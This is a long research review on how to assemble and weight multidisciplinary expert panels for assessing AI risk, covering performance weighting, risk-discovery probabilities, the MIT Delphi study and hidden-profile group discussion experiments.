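The last step is to give no weight to experts whose calibration scores fall below a cut-off. The model needs this cut-off so that, in the long run, experts get the highest expected score by stating what they really believe. The analyst tries different cut-offs and keeps the one that gives the pool the highest product of calibration and information. In this example, any cut-off between 0.10 and 0.62 would give weight only to B.

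### How well performance weights work

Cooke and colleagues tested the model on 49 studies conducted since 2006, with 580 test questions on subjects such as volcanoes, food prices and political violence. They set the weights using 80% of a study's questions, scored the pooled judgments on the rest, and repeated this with different splits. In 42 of the 49 studies, performance weights scored higher than equal weights on calibration multiplied by information. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of performance weights scoring higher in at least 42 studies would be less than one in five million.

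The gain from performance weighting came from narrower ranges, not better calibration. On the held-back questions, the average calibration score was 0.43 with performance weights and 0.54 with equal weights. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would average 0.5. In an earlier analysis of 33 studies, Colson and Cooke found that performance weighting roughly doubled the information score, which corresponds to ranges about half as wide. Performance weighting is therefore most useful to someone who needs precise estimates, and may add little for a panel that mainly wants to avoid overconfidence.

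Cooke and colleagues also tested whether the experts differed only by luck. For each study, they created 1,000 shuffled panels by randomly redistributing the answers to each question among the experts. If the experts differed only by luck, real panels should score much like shuffled ones. But in 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average calibration score was higher than that of 95% of the shuffled panels, which would happen by chance in only two or three studies. The experts' scores also varied more than luck could plausibly explain. Cooke and colleagues estimate that luck might account for the differences in about a fifth of the studies.

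This is strong evidence that some experts consistently do better than others on a given set of test questions, but it doesn't show why. Some may be better at judging uncertainty in general, while others may have done well because the questions were about their own field. On a panel from several disciplines, only general skill at judging uncertainty justifies giving someone more weight on every topic.

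### Objections to the validation

Performance weighting did better than equal weighting in 32 of Colson and Cooke's 33 studies when tested on the same questions that set the weights, so the dispute is about whether it also does better on new questions. Colson and Cooke review several earlier tests, which had mixed results. Clemen left out one question at a time and found that performance weights did better in nine of 14 studies, which was not statistically significant. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage in a set of 28 studies but none in a larger set of 40.

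Colson and Cooke reply that leaving out one question at a time is biased against performance weights. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of landing heads and another gives it 20%. After five heads and five tails, they have done equally well and get equal weight, so their pooled forecast is 50%. If the analyst leaves out one of the tails, the first expert appears to have done four times as well as the second. The pooled forecast for heads then rises to 68%, which leaves only 32% for the missing tail. Leaving out a head likewise leaves only 32% for that head, because the expert who was wrong about the missing question gains weight each time.

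Testing on a fifth of the questions has its own weakness, because a study with ten questions leaves only two to score. The weights can also be very unstable. In a study of melting ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 test questions, seven experts had all of the weight or none, depending on which 13 questions the analyst used. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that these tests support the method in general but not any particular set of weights.

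Bolger and Rowe are among the main critics of performance weighting (*The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*, 2015). Opponents argue that stable differences between experts are too hard to measure, according to Hanea, Burgman and colleagues in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*. The shuffling test answers part of this objection, but it uses only test questions. The studies' real questions were mostly about things nobody could observe soon, so researchers can rarely check whether weights that worked on the test questions also worked on the real ones. Cooke, who developed the model, also co-wrote both large validation studies.

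### Four ways of weighting a mixed panel

**Weighting each person equally** requires no test questions, and the pools that did so were well calibrated in Cooke and colleagues' tests. On a mixed panel, though, the average keeps much of any bias specific to the largest discipline.

**Equal weight per discipline.** Averaging within each field first, then across fields, prevents this, but it can give one person far too much influence. Suppose a panel has ten computer scientists, six economists, three security researchers and one philosopher. Each of the first three groups puts the chance of a catastrophe at 4% on average, and the philosopher puts it at 60%. The table assumes equally skilled members whose errors correlate at 0.5 within a field and 0.3 between fields, the illustrative values used earlier.

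| Rule | Philosopher's weight | Panel's estimate | Typical error, as a share of one member's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight per person | 5% | 6.8% | 63% |
| Equal weight per discipline | 25% | 18% | 63% |
| Weights that minimise the error | 12% | 10.8% | 62% |

Giving each discipline equal weight nearly triples the panel's estimate without making it more accurate on average. This weighting balances the fields better, but it relies so heavily on one philosopher that their personal errors cancel the benefit. The estimate also depends on how the organiser defines a discipline. If the security researchers count as computer scientists, there are three fields instead of four, and the estimate rises to 22.7% even though no panellist's judgment has changed.

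Being the panel's only philosopher isn't a reason to count ten times as much as each computer scientist. The philosopher may still be right, so a good panel would report the disagreement alongside the average. Equal weight per discipline makes more sense when each field has several members and the fields have opposite biases. Recruiting five people from each of the four fields would reduce the typical error to 61% without giving anyone extra weight.

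**Performance weights** have the most evidence behind them, but they can remove the variety that the organiser wanted. In 12 of the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke analysed, the most commonly used version of the model gave the same result as relying on the single best expert. In Cooke and colleagues' 49 studies, the product of calibration and information for performance weights was typically 2.0 times that for equal weights when one person received all the weight, and 1.4 times otherwise. The analysis doesn't compare single-discipline panels with mixed ones, but it shows that a very well-calibrated individual can be more useful than the variety of a whole panel, at least by this measure.

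Mannes, Soll and Larrick (2014) proposed a compromise, which they called a "select crowd". The organiser ranks people by past accuracy and takes a plain average of the judgments of the best few. This keeps some of the benefit of averaging and doesn't require precise weights.

Hanea and colleagues tested a similar idea in a forecasting tournament about world events. They put the best performers from one year into a group of about ten for the next year, without telling them the group was special. In 2013–14, this group was more accurate than the other groups, but the difference was not statistically significant. The same was true in the other years that had such a group. Using Cooke's weights within the 2013–14 group improved its score slightly, but this difference wasn't significant either, and the weights were based on the same questions used to score the group. Past accuracy therefore seems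 a useful guide, but these results can't show whether selecting people is better than weighting them.

Selecting people only by their forecasting record could also leave a panel with no one who understands an important part of the problem. The biologists who correctly saw how AI could raise the risk of an epidemic, but misjudged when AI would become capable enough to do so, might all have lost their places to better forecasters who knew nothing about laboratories. An organiser could avoid this by choosing the best forecasters within each field, although smaller fields would have fewer candidates with good records.

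### Test questions for an AI risk panel

Performance weights and select crowds both depend on good test questions. According to *World Health Organization Estimates of the Relative Contributions of Food*, the ideal question is one whose answer nobody knows when the experts respond but which becomes known later. Questions about the past can also work if only the analysts have the answers. For *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices*, the facilitator used questions about past changes in food prices to weight experts' forecasts of future changes.

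Cooke and colleagues suggest looking for measurements that someone has already made but not published. AI offers plenty of these, and an organiser could ask for ranges on quantities such as:

- a new model's scores on safety tests that an evaluator has run but not released
- the share of companies using AI in a forthcoming official survey
- the losses from AI-enabled fraud in a police force's next annual report
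- the number of investigations that regulators will open under a particular AI law in the next six months

Numerical questions like these are more informative than asking whether a rare disaster will happen this year, because almost everyone will correctly give the disaster a low probability.

The choice of questions can determine which discipline gets the most weight. Suppose a machine-learning researcher and a lawyer are each well calibrated in their own field and overconfident in the other's. On ten questions about AI models, one true value falls below the researcher's range and one above, while three fall below the lawyer's range and three above. The researcher's calibration score is 0.83 and the lawyer's is 0.002. If their ranges are equally wide, the researcher gets more than 450 times the lawyer's weight. If the ten questions were about law instead, the lawyer would get the greater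 weight by the same margin.

Scoring the lawyer and the researcher on all 20 questions gives them equal weight but hides what each of them knows. Both get a calibration score of only 0.006, because each did badly on half of the questions. It is better to score each topic separately and use those weights only for that topic, so that the lawyer's judgments count most on regulation and the researcher's on what AI models can do. This takes many more questions, however. With four topics and ten questions on each, every member would have to answer 40 questions before the panel started on the real risks, and ten questions are barely enough to judge anyone's calibration.

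One version of the classical model calculates a separate information score for each question, so that experts can reduce their own weight by giving a wide range when they know little. A lawyer could then answer questions about computer chips without affecting the result much. This works only if people recognise the limits of their knowledge. Hanea and colleagues found no reliable relationship between forecasters' confidence and their accuracy, but they compared different people, not one person's answers on different topics. *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination* mentions anecdotal evidence that this version improves as experts get more training in judging probabilities.

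Even good test questions justify the weights only for judgments similar to those questions. Someone whose forecasts of next year's fraud losses are well calibrated deserves extra weight on forecasts of fraud over the next few years. The 2022 tournament gives no reason to assume that the same skill applies to estimating the chance of human extinction by 2100, so equal weights are easier to defend for that question.

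## Finding risks that one discipline would miss

A panel can't estimate the probability of a harm that none of its members has thought of. For the panel to identify a risk, one member has to notice it and the others have to keep it on the list. Unlike the accuracy of the panel's estimates, its coverage (the share of real risks it identifies) doesn't depend on members' errors canceling out.

In the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, one participant pointed to the statistical formulas that hospitals use to estimate kidney function. Some of them overestimate it in certain groups of patients, who are then less likely to get a transplant. A kidney specialist is far more likely than a machine-learning researcher to think of this problem, but the researcher can see why it matters once someone mentions it.

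### The chance that somebody notices

If each of *n* assessors independently has a probability *p* of noticing a risk, the chance that at least one of them notices it is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

The part after the first minus sign is the chance that everybody misses it.

Suppose there are two risks, one typical of field A and one typical of field B. Each person has a 40% chance of noticing their own field's risk and a 5% chance of noticing the other. These are the results for panels of six:

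| Members from A and B | Chance of finding A's risk | Chance of finding B's risk | Average number found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 0 | 95% | 26% | 1.22 |
| 5 and 1 | 93% | 54% | 1.46 |
| 4 and 2 | 88% | 71% | 1.59 |
| 3 and 3 | 81% | 81% | 1.63 |

The first outsider makes the most difference, doubling the chance of finding B's risk while lowering the chance of finding A's by less than three percentage points. A group drawn only from field A would need 33 people to have the same 81% chance of finding B's risk.

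The best split between fields depends on how much each risk matters. If A's risk matters more than about four times as much as B's, six members from field A do better than three from each field. But replacing one of the six with someone from field B is still worthwhile unless A's risk matters at least about ten times as much. With these made-up probabilities, one or two people from each additional field provide most of the benefit. *Provocation on Expertise in Social Impact Evaluations of Generative AI (and Beyond)* (2024) lists the number of experts needed of each type as an open question.

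### What independence assumes

In the formula, each colleague has a separate chance of noticing a risk, but people with the same training often overlook the same things. In the extreme case, everyone in a field notices the same risks. Six people from field A then have a 40% chance of finding A's risk and a 5% chance of finding B's, no better than one person. A panel with three people from each field has a 43% chance of finding each risk. Shared blind spots reduce every panel's coverage but increase the mixed panel's relative advantage. It finds nearly twice as many risks as the single-field panel in this extreme case, compared with a third more when everyone's chances are independent.

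Independence also requires people to write their lists before they see anyone else's. And the formula assumes that the panel keeps every real risk anyone suggests, but the panel may drop a risk that its other members don't understand.

### Evidence from usability inspections

Software designers have measured this kind of discovery for decades. In a heuristic evaluation, several people separately inspect a design and list where it breaks recognised design principles. Nielsen and Molich (1990), in *Heuristic Evaluation of User Interfaces*, reported four experiments in which individual evaluators found only 20% to 51% of the problems.

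Nielsen (1992), in *Finding Usability Problems Through Heuristic Evaluation*, tested whether a second specialism helped people find usability problems. Three groups read a printed exchange between a customer and a telephone banking system, which contained 16 known problems. Nielsen later formed teams by randomly combining individuals' lists of problems, so team members could not influence one another.

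| Evaluators | Number of people | Found by one person, on average | Found by a team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science students | 31 | 22% | 51% (five people) |
| Usability specialists | 19 | 41% | 74% (three), 87% (five) |
| Specialists in both usability and telephone systems | 14 | 60% | 81% (two), 90% (three) |

These results also test the discovery formula. If each student had a 22% chance of noticing every problem, five students would find 71% of the problems, but they found only 51% because some problems were much easier to notice than others. About 68% of the students noticed that an error message came far too late, and none noticed that the system used "press" and "enter" for the same action. Applying the formula to each problem separately and averaging the results gives 49%, close to the real figure. Anyone who plans a risk panel using one average probability will therefore overestimate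 how many risks it will find, because its members will keep finding the same obvious risks instead of the obscure ones.

Knowledge of telephones mattered most for five of the 16 problems, which account for about two-thirds of the gap between the two groups of specialists. For example, the system told callers to "enter one for account information", so they heard the number before they knew whether they wanted that option. Only 11% of the usability specialists noticed this, compared with 71% of those who also knew telephone systems. At these rates, a team of five usability specialists would have a 44% chance of finding the problem, and two people with both kinds of expertise would have a 92% chance. The usability specialists' oversight was understandable, because putting the number first is probably the better design on a screen.

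Nielsen compared people with one specialism to people with two, not single-field teams to mixed ones. The experiment had no group of telephone engineers without usability training, so it can't show whether a usability specialist and an engineer together would match two people who know both subjects. It suggests that an organiser should look for people who have worked in two relevant fields, although they are scarce and may be expensive.

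The percentages also depend on the list of known problems, which came from the evaluators, so a problem they all missed doesn't lower anyone's score. Nielsen's first version of the list lacked six of the 16 problems.

### What lists of AI risks leave out

The frameworks in the AI Risk Repository are similarly uneven, and on average they cover only a third of its risk types. Slattery and colleagues found that the welfare and rights of AI systems was the type most often absent, appearing in 3% of frameworks, while risks from interacting AI agents appeared in 7%. More than 75% of frameworks discuss the broad area of safety failures and limitations in AI systems.

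Combining several frameworks helps less than the average suggests, because frameworks include some types of risk much less often than others. Among ten frameworks chosen at random, there is only a 52% chance that at least one includes risks from interacting agents, and a 26% chance that at least one includes AI welfare. If frameworks were equally likely to include every type of risk, ten of them would together cover 98% of the types.

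Slattery and colleagues did not sort the frameworks by their authors' disciplines, so these gaps could have other causes. For instance, thirteen of the 74 documents are specifically about large language models, and their authors may have left out other risks on purpose.

*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to comparing different kinds of expert. It collects the risks that developers describe in "model cards", the documents that accompany AI models on the sharing site Hugging Face. It compares these with 967 risks that researchers had identified, taken from an earlier version of the AI Risk Repository, and with 869 real incidents, mostly known from news reports. Developers concentrated on technical problems such as bias and model limitations, while researchers paid more attention to governance and effects on society.

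| Type of risk | Share of developers' risks | Share of researchers' risks | Share of incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |

Each group came closer to the incident record on one of these types, which is some evidence that the groups would complement each other. But each type made up a smaller share of both groups' lists than of the recorded incidents. Rao and colleagues suggest that these harms are hard to foresee because they depend on unpredictable human behaviour. If so, a panel of developers and researchers might benefit from adding someone who studies fraud or propaganda, though the comparison did not include such people.

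These shares measure emphasis more than coverage. A list with a single entry on fraud still covers fraud, and researchers may reasonably give space to dangers that have not yet caused any incidents. Developers and researchers are also occupations rather than disciplines, and many people in both groups trained in computer science. The smaller gaps may not be real, because Rao and colleagues used an AI model to sort much of the material. When they checked 50 of the developers' risks by hand, the model's labels matched theirs on 84%.

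Studying red teams, which search an AI system for weaknesses and ways to misuse it, would be a good way to measure the effect of mixing disciplines more directly. Bengio and colleagues report that a red team's composition and instructions can significantly influence which risks it covers, and that a team's failure to find a risk does not mean the risk is low. But teams may seldom be mixed. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) draws on interviews with 22 practitioners, none of whom reported working with experts from outside computer science on red teaming. Some had done so on other projects, such as drug discovery. One thought that scholars in the humanities and social sciences would be more sensitive to certain ideas than computer scientists are. That is plausible, but it is an opinion rather than a count of the risks each group finds.

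### The MIT Delphi study

The study by Saeri and colleagues is the largest of these exercises to involve a broad panel, but it did not test which risks such a panel would find on its own, because the organisers gave the 272 participants a list of 24 risks. It is more useful for assessing whether a broad panel can judge how important a listed risk is compared with risks from other fields.

The three rounds ran from September to November 2025. The organisers defined the five levels of severity for ten kinds of harm, including deaths, financial loss, and damage to democracy and privacy. The middle level, for example, meant up to 99 casualties or a loss of $1 million to $100 million.

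Participants rated each risk twice, once assuming that governments and companies carry on as before and once assuming that they make practical and cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Those efforts cut the number of risks with at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years from 18 to five, but all 24 were still at 5% or more. These were the five most severe risks if nothing changes:

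| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9% to 26.4% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0% to 21.6% |
| Cyberattacks and weapons | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1% to 27.5% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1% to 24.8% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9% to 18.1% |

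The severity scores are almost identical, so the order of these five means very little.

The panel was broad in some ways. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* mentions risk managers from banks, staff of government AI safety institutes, professors and policymakers. Of the panel members whose employer is known, 45% worked at universities, 24% at other research organisations, 5% in government and 4% at leading AI companies. About 68% of the panel were men, and 79% of members whose region is known were from Europe or North America.

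Saeri and colleagues do not report the participants' academic fields. Participants needed either two years' experience in a relevant role or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk or governance, so a fraud investigator or an epidemiologist who had never worked on AI would not have qualified, even though their knowledge might have been useful.

The closest thing to a breakdown by field is the list of risks that participants said they knew about. The average participant claimed expertise in about eight of the 24 risks. Lack of transparency in AI systems had the most self-declared experts, with 163, and environmental harm had the fewest, with 34. A random group of ten people from this panel would have about a one in four chance of including no expert on environmental harm.

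Participants rated the severity only of risks they knew about, so the ranking compares scores from different groups of people. Saeri and colleagues warn that experts may be especially worried about their own area. For example, the specialists who rated environmental harm gave it a 12% chance of causing a catastrophe even with practical efforts to reduce it, and no other risk scored higher. They may be right, or the figure may be high because only people who had chosen to study the problem rated it. If everyone also rated a few of the same risks, organisers could see which groups tend to give higher scores.

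Everyone did get to choose up to three top concerns from all 24 risks. If people had chosen three at random, each risk would have received about 12.5%. The leading choices were:

- cyberattacks and weapons (26.8%)
- concentration of power (23.5%)
- disinformation and surveillance (22.1%)
- loss of a shared sense of reality (21.6%)
- AI systems with dangerous capabilities (21.6%)

Three of these are also among the five most severe risks, so the whole panel and the specialists partly agreed. They disagreed about other risks, such as overreliance on AI. Nobody has compared either ranking with outcomes, so it is unclear which is better. It would be useful to compare how often people chose risks from inside and outside their own areas.

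The study also shows how a questionnaire can limit what a broad panel can express. AI welfare was one of the listed risks, but none of the ten kinds of harm applied to AI systems themselves. Participants found the question hard to interpret, and Saeri and colleagues caution against taking the low ratings to mean that participants thought the risk was unimportant.

### False alarms

A longer list of risks is not necessarily better. Bailey and colleagues compared an inspection of a telephone billing system with tests on real users. The inspection produced up to 43 suggested changes, but the tests showed that only two were needed for the best performance.

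Nielsen argues that user tests can miss real problems. An inconsistent layout might slow each user down by less than a second, which few tests would detect, but the lost time adds up if thousands of people use the system every day. Showing that a warning was false is even harder with AI risks, because a harm that hasn't happened yet may still happen.

If each mistaken idea occurs to only one person, the number of false alarms depends on the panel's size, not its mix of disciplines. But a mixed panel could also raise false alarms that specialists would avoid. For example, a lawyer might list an attack that any security researcher knows is impossible.

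It would be better for organisers to keep every suggested risk at first, and then ask someone from the relevant field to check it, than to keep only the risks that at least two people list independently. Requiring two people would especially reduce the chance that a mixed panel keeps a risk. With the probabilities used earlier, six people from field A would still have a 77% chance of keeping their own field's risk, but only a 3% chance of keeping field B's. With three people from each field, the chance of keeping each field's risk would fall from 81% to 42%.

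Having several disciplines available can also help assessors judge whether a result is harmful. Practitioners interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* described cases in which it was legally unclear whether an AI system's answer was harmful, and so whether their attack had succeeded. One said that classifying harms often requires expertise in the subject. A lawyer could therefore help decide which results matter, even without suggesting any new attacks.

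### Repetition and diluted priorities

Experts from different disciplines may also list the same risk under different names. An engineer's "hallucination" and a lawyer's "negligent misstatement" could both refer to a chatbot giving a customer false advice. An organiser who counts them separately will overestimate how many risks the panel found and may give this one too much weight.

Rao and colleagues extracted 37,401 mentions of risks from model cards, but only 2,863 distinct risks remained after they removed repetition, about one for every 13 mentions. Much of the repetition came from developers copying text, so a panel's list of risks would probably shrink much less. The work took an AI model, two kinds of automatic matching and a manual review. Merging entries can also erase useful distinctions, because two risks that sound alike may need different safeguards.

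Minor risks can crowd out serious ones on a list, even when every entry is real and distinct. Across six systems that Nielsen examined, an individual evaluator found 42% of the major problems and 32% of the minor ones. But the systems had so many more minor problems that the typical list still contained about twice as many minor problems as major ones.

The second specialism also helped more with minor problems than with major ones. In the telephone banking experiment, it raised the share of major problems that one person found from 46% to 61%, and the share of minor ones from 36% to 59%. If AI risk panels behave similarly, many of the extra risks a panel finds by adding a discipline will be less serious. Finding them is still useful, but it makes ranking the results more important.

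Ranking risks also takes time. Saeri and colleagues kept their categories broad because participants already had to rate each risk in several ways, and splitting the categories would have burdened them too much. As a result, "cyberattacks and weapons" includes both a government's autonomous weapons and a lone criminal's use of an ordinary chatbot. A panel that finds 200 specific risks may have to merge many of them before estimating them, and lose some of the detail its specialists provided.

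### Cheaper ways to find more risks

Slattery and colleagues suggest using their 24 types as a checklist when reviewing an AI system's design. A checklist could replace an extra discipline if it helps people notice enough risks from outside their own field. In the earlier example, three people from each field have an 81% chance of finding B's risk. Six people from field A could match that if a checklist raised each person's chance of noticing it from 5% to about 25%. They would also keep their 95% chance of finding their own field's risk.

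However, a heading on a checklist doesn't tell people what to look for. Usability evaluators already work from a short list of principles, such as limiting how much users have to remember. The telephone menu broke that principle, but most of the usability specialists missed the problem. Another principle is to give users a clearly marked way out. Across Nielsen's six systems, teams of three found only 40% of the violations of that principle, compared with 63% of all problems. A checklist also contains only risks that somebody has already found, so it is least useful for new ones.

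Changing the task can also help. In *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025), some participants read stories about healthcare AI, others also discussed them interactively, and a control group did neither. In the control group, 79% of the harms people listed were about health, loss of services or privacy. Their answers were about as varied as if they were spread evenly over five types of harm, compared with nearly eight for those who only read the stories and 13 for those who also discussed them. Some types, including political and cultural harms, appeared only in the discussion group. Variety increased greatly without any change in the panel's disciplines, but the measure doesn't show how many of the additional harms were realistic or important.

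Organisers can also ask an AI model to suggest risks. Rao and colleagues describe several tools that do this, including one that draws on model cards for other models and a database of incidents. Such a tool may miss risks that its sources leave out. If it relied on model cards alone, for example, it would have little information about malicious use.

Another option is to prompt one AI model to answer several times, as a lawyer, an economist, a doctor and so on. The model was probably trained on far more text about each field than a typical outsider has read, so it may identify risks that a panel of computer scientists would miss. But these simulated specialists all come from the same model and may have the same blind spots, in which case adding more of them would reveal few new risks.

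An organiser could test this by asking a mixed panel, a single-field panel with a checklist and an AI model to separately list the risks of the same system. Specialists who don't know where each entry came from would then merge duplicates and reject false alarms. The most useful result would be the number of serious risks that appeared on only one list, because a long list may contain nothing the others lack.

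## What discussion between disciplines adds and costs

Some facts change an estimate only in combination, and averaging people's estimates doesn't combine the facts behind them. Suppose a panel is estimating the chance that AI will help an amateur make a dangerous virus. A virologist knows that amateurs nearly always fail at one laboratory step, and an AI evaluator knows that a new model gives good advice on that step. Neither fact is very alarming alone, so both people give low estimates, and the average is low too. If they talk to each other, both should raise their estimates.

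Discussion can also show how much evidence the members have in common. An organiser who extremizes an average has to estimate this overlap, but an engineer and an economist who meet can tell each other what they have read.

Discussion makes people's estimates less independent. Suppose five people's estimates are each typically 20 points off, and their errors have a correlation of 0.3. Their average is then typically 13.3 points off. If they adopt one another's arguments and the correlation rises to 0.7, each person's typical error must fall to about 15 points for the average to be as accurate as before.

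### The hidden-profile experiment

Groups often fail to discuss what only one member knows. In their classic study, *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) asked groups of four students to choose the best of three imaginary candidates for student president. Each candidate had 16 characteristics, which other students had rated beforehand. Candidate A had eight good characteristics and four bad ones, B and C had four of each, and the rest were neutral.

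In some groups, every member read everything. In others, each member read all of A's bad points but only two of the good ones, and all of B's good points but only one of the bad ones. B therefore looked best to most individuals, although the members together had all of A's good points. Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile. In a third set of groups, two members read a selection that favoured B, and the other two read one that favoured C. The experimenters warned everyone that their information might be incomplete and that other members might know more.

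| What members read | Preferred A before discussion | Preferred A after discussion | Groups that chose A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 67% | 85% | 83% |
| A selection favouring B | 25% | 20% | 24% |
| Selections favouring B or C | 21% | 17% | 12% |

Only seven of the 38 groups with divided information (18%) chose A, less than the one-third expected if they had picked at random. Discussion strengthened the initial mistake. In 47 of the experiment's 56 groups, one candidate had the most support before discussion, and that candidate won in 43 of them. Each of the seven groups that chose A included at least two people who already preferred A.

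Stasser and Titus explain this with a model of which facts get mentioned. If each person who knows a fact has a 30% chance of mentioning it, a fact known to all four members has a 76% chance of coming up, and a fact known to only one has a 30% chance. In a group of ten, the chances are 97% and 30%. People also tend to mention facts that support the option they already prefer. After the discussion, members with divided information remembered more of the winner's good points, most of which they had read beforehand, but hardly any more of the facts against the winner.

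Candidate A was "best" only in having the most points in its favour, and a third of the students who read everything preferred someone else. Lightle, Kagel and Arkes (2008) removed this ambiguity by rating each characteristic numerically and paying people to choose the candidate with the highest total, but groups still did worse than guessing.

Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 hidden-profile studies in 2012. According to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, they found that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when the information was divided among members than when everyone had all of it. *‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’* (Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues, 2021) reports from the same analysis that the quality of a group's decision had a correlation of 0.56 with the share of unique facts the group mentioned,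 but only 0.25 with the share of the discussion it spent on them. Mentioning each specialist's facts at all therefore seems to matter more than discussing them at length.

These experiments are designed to be hard. In most real discussions, the facts everyone knows probably point in roughly the right direction, so a group loses little by overlooking the rest. But organisers recruit people from several disciplines because they expect someone to know something that would change the others' minds, and ordinary discussion works worst in that situation.

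### Why hearing the facts may not be enough

People can also hear the decisive facts and discount them. In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt gave individuals partial information about job candidates, then a written record of a discussion that revealed all the facts. Participants hardly ever found the best candidate, even without group pressure. Nicholson and colleagues cite a calculation that almost half of all groups would fail because of such discounting alone, even if they exchanged every fact.

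Hearing other people's conclusions too early makes people less likely to find the right answer. In an experiment by Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt that Nicholson and colleagues describe, 61% of people solved a hidden profile when they didn't know the other members' preferences, but only 28% did when they knew them, even if one of those preferences was correct. Among face-to-face groups, 40% succeeded when they exchanged facts before preferences, compared with 7% when they exchanged preferences first. An AI risk panel that starts by asking each member for a probability of catastrophe is using the less successful order.

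Researchers have tried many other remedies. Changing the size of the group or making it answerable to an outside audience did not help, but ranking all the options and telling members who knew what did. Members of a mixed panel should know who knows what without being told, because they can see from a virologist's job title whom to ask about viruses. The title is less useful for finding facts that nobody would expect a virologist to know.

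Real disagreement within a group improved both the exchange of facts and the decision. Staged disagreement had mixed results. When experimenters told each member to argue for a different candidate, members shared more unique facts but made no better decisions. Groups with an appointed devil's advocate made better decisions but also had more personal friction. Nicholson and colleagues had good results with a gentler method, in which the group imagines that its decision has already failed and works out why.

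It may also help if members know each other. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale had groups of three identify a suspect in a criminal case. Groups of strangers did best when everyone had the same clues. When each member had unique clues, groups in which at least two people knew each other did best, because they pooled their information while strangers combined only their opinions. Experts from different fields are more likely to be strangers than experts from the same field, so a mixed panel may have more information to share but less practice sharing it.

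### Specialists and planning

In a hidden-profile experiment, experimenters make someone a "specialist" by handing them a sheet of facts. *Bringing in the Experts* (Woolley, Gerbasi and colleagues, 2008) studied real differences in ability instead. The experimenters gave 41 teams of four a large amount of evidence about a simulated terrorist plot and asked them to work out what the plotters intended. Only some teams included people with exceptional skills relevant to the evidence, such as a very good memory for faces. The experimenters also had some of the teams plan beforehand how to divide the work and combine the results.

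Teams needed both specialists and planning to do well. In teams that did not plan, having specialists lowered performance, possibly because a specialist's findings are useful only if someone connects them with everyone else's, and nobody had that job. The specialists differed in measured ability, not discipline, so the experiment is indirect evidence about panels that mix disciplines. But the teams' task had a right answer, unlike the tasks in most research on teams.

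Horowitz, Stewart and colleagues (2019) measured forecasting accuracy in *What Makes Foreign Policy Teams Tick*, using data from a US government-sponsored tournament in which thousands of participants forecast world events. Teams were more accurate than individuals, and an analysis of what team members wrote to one another showed that more cooperative teams were more accurate. Cooperation may not have caused the accuracy, since keen and able forecasters may also write more helpful comments. The researchers also didn't compare single-discipline teams with mixed ones. But the result fits the laboratory evidence, in which groups do better when their members share what they know. Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch found the same relationship in *Information Sharing and Team Performance*, which covers 72 studies with almost 4,800 groups.

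### Diversity and performance in working teams

Diverse teams perform only very slightly better on average than less diverse ones, which suggests that the gains from varied knowledge don't usually outweigh the difficulties of using it. Wallrich, Opara and colleagues (2024) found this in *The Relationship Between Team Diversity and Team Performance*, which combined 2,638 correlations from 615 reports. They registered their methods in advance, which makes it harder to choose an analysis for its results.

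Disciplinary diversity falls under two of their headings. Job-related diversity includes members' functions within an organisation, and cognitive diversity includes the degrees they hold. Both headings also cover other things, such as length of service and level of education.

| Kind of diversity | Average correlation with performance | 95% interval | Range for 80% of true correlations |
|---|---|---|---|
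| Job-related | 0.042 | 0.025 to 0.058 | −0.150 to 0.233 |
| Cognitive | 0.020 | 0.001 to 0.039 | −0.171 to 0.212 |

A correlation of 0.042 means that a team with above-average job-related diversity has about a 51% chance of above-average performance, compared with 49% for a less diverse team. The range in the last column matters more to an organiser than this average, because diversity evidently helps some teams and hurts others. At the top of the job-related range, the more diverse team's chance is about 57%, and at the bottom it is about 45%.

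The correlation between all kinds of diversity combined and team performance was 0.058 in research and development teams and 0.020 in other teams. Job-related and cognitive diversity both correlated more positively with performance when the task was complex. An AI risk panel resembles a research team more than a sales team, so 0.058 may be the better guide, though that correlation is still small.

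This is limited evidence about accuracy because the studies measured performance by outcomes such as productivity, creativity or profit, and nearly half of the correlations came from management teams. Researchers also rarely looked for an ideal amount of diversity. Of 534 English-language reports, 33 tested for a curved relationship, and only one of those properly checked whether performance peaked and then fell. If one or two outsiders help a lot but ten get in each other's way, a straight-line correlation could be close to zero and hide the benefit of adding the first few.

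### What coordination costs

Studies of scientific projects show that poor coordination can take away some of the benefit of collaboration. In *Collaborative Research Across Disciplinary and Organizational Boundaries* (2005), Jonathon Cummings and Sara Kiesler examined 62 projects funded by the US National Science Foundation. Projects spread over several universities were less well coordinated and reported fewer successes than projects at a single university. Projects with many disciplines did not have the same disadvantage. In a 2007 study of 491 projects, Cummings and Kiesler found that researchers did less to coordinate their work when more universities took part, which statistically explained why these projects produced less.

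On this evidence, some of the trouble people blame on mixing disciplines may come from members working far apart, since a project that needs a rare specialist often has to recruit one from another place. A panel whose members all work online has the problems of distance whether or not it mixes disciplines.

Disciplinary variety does seem to be a disadvantage in large groups. *Group Heterogeneity Increases the Risks of Large Group Size* (Cummings, Kiesler and colleagues, 2013) tracked the publications and citations of 549 research groups. Larger groups produced more than smaller ones, but each additional member contributed less if the group covered many disciplines or institutions.

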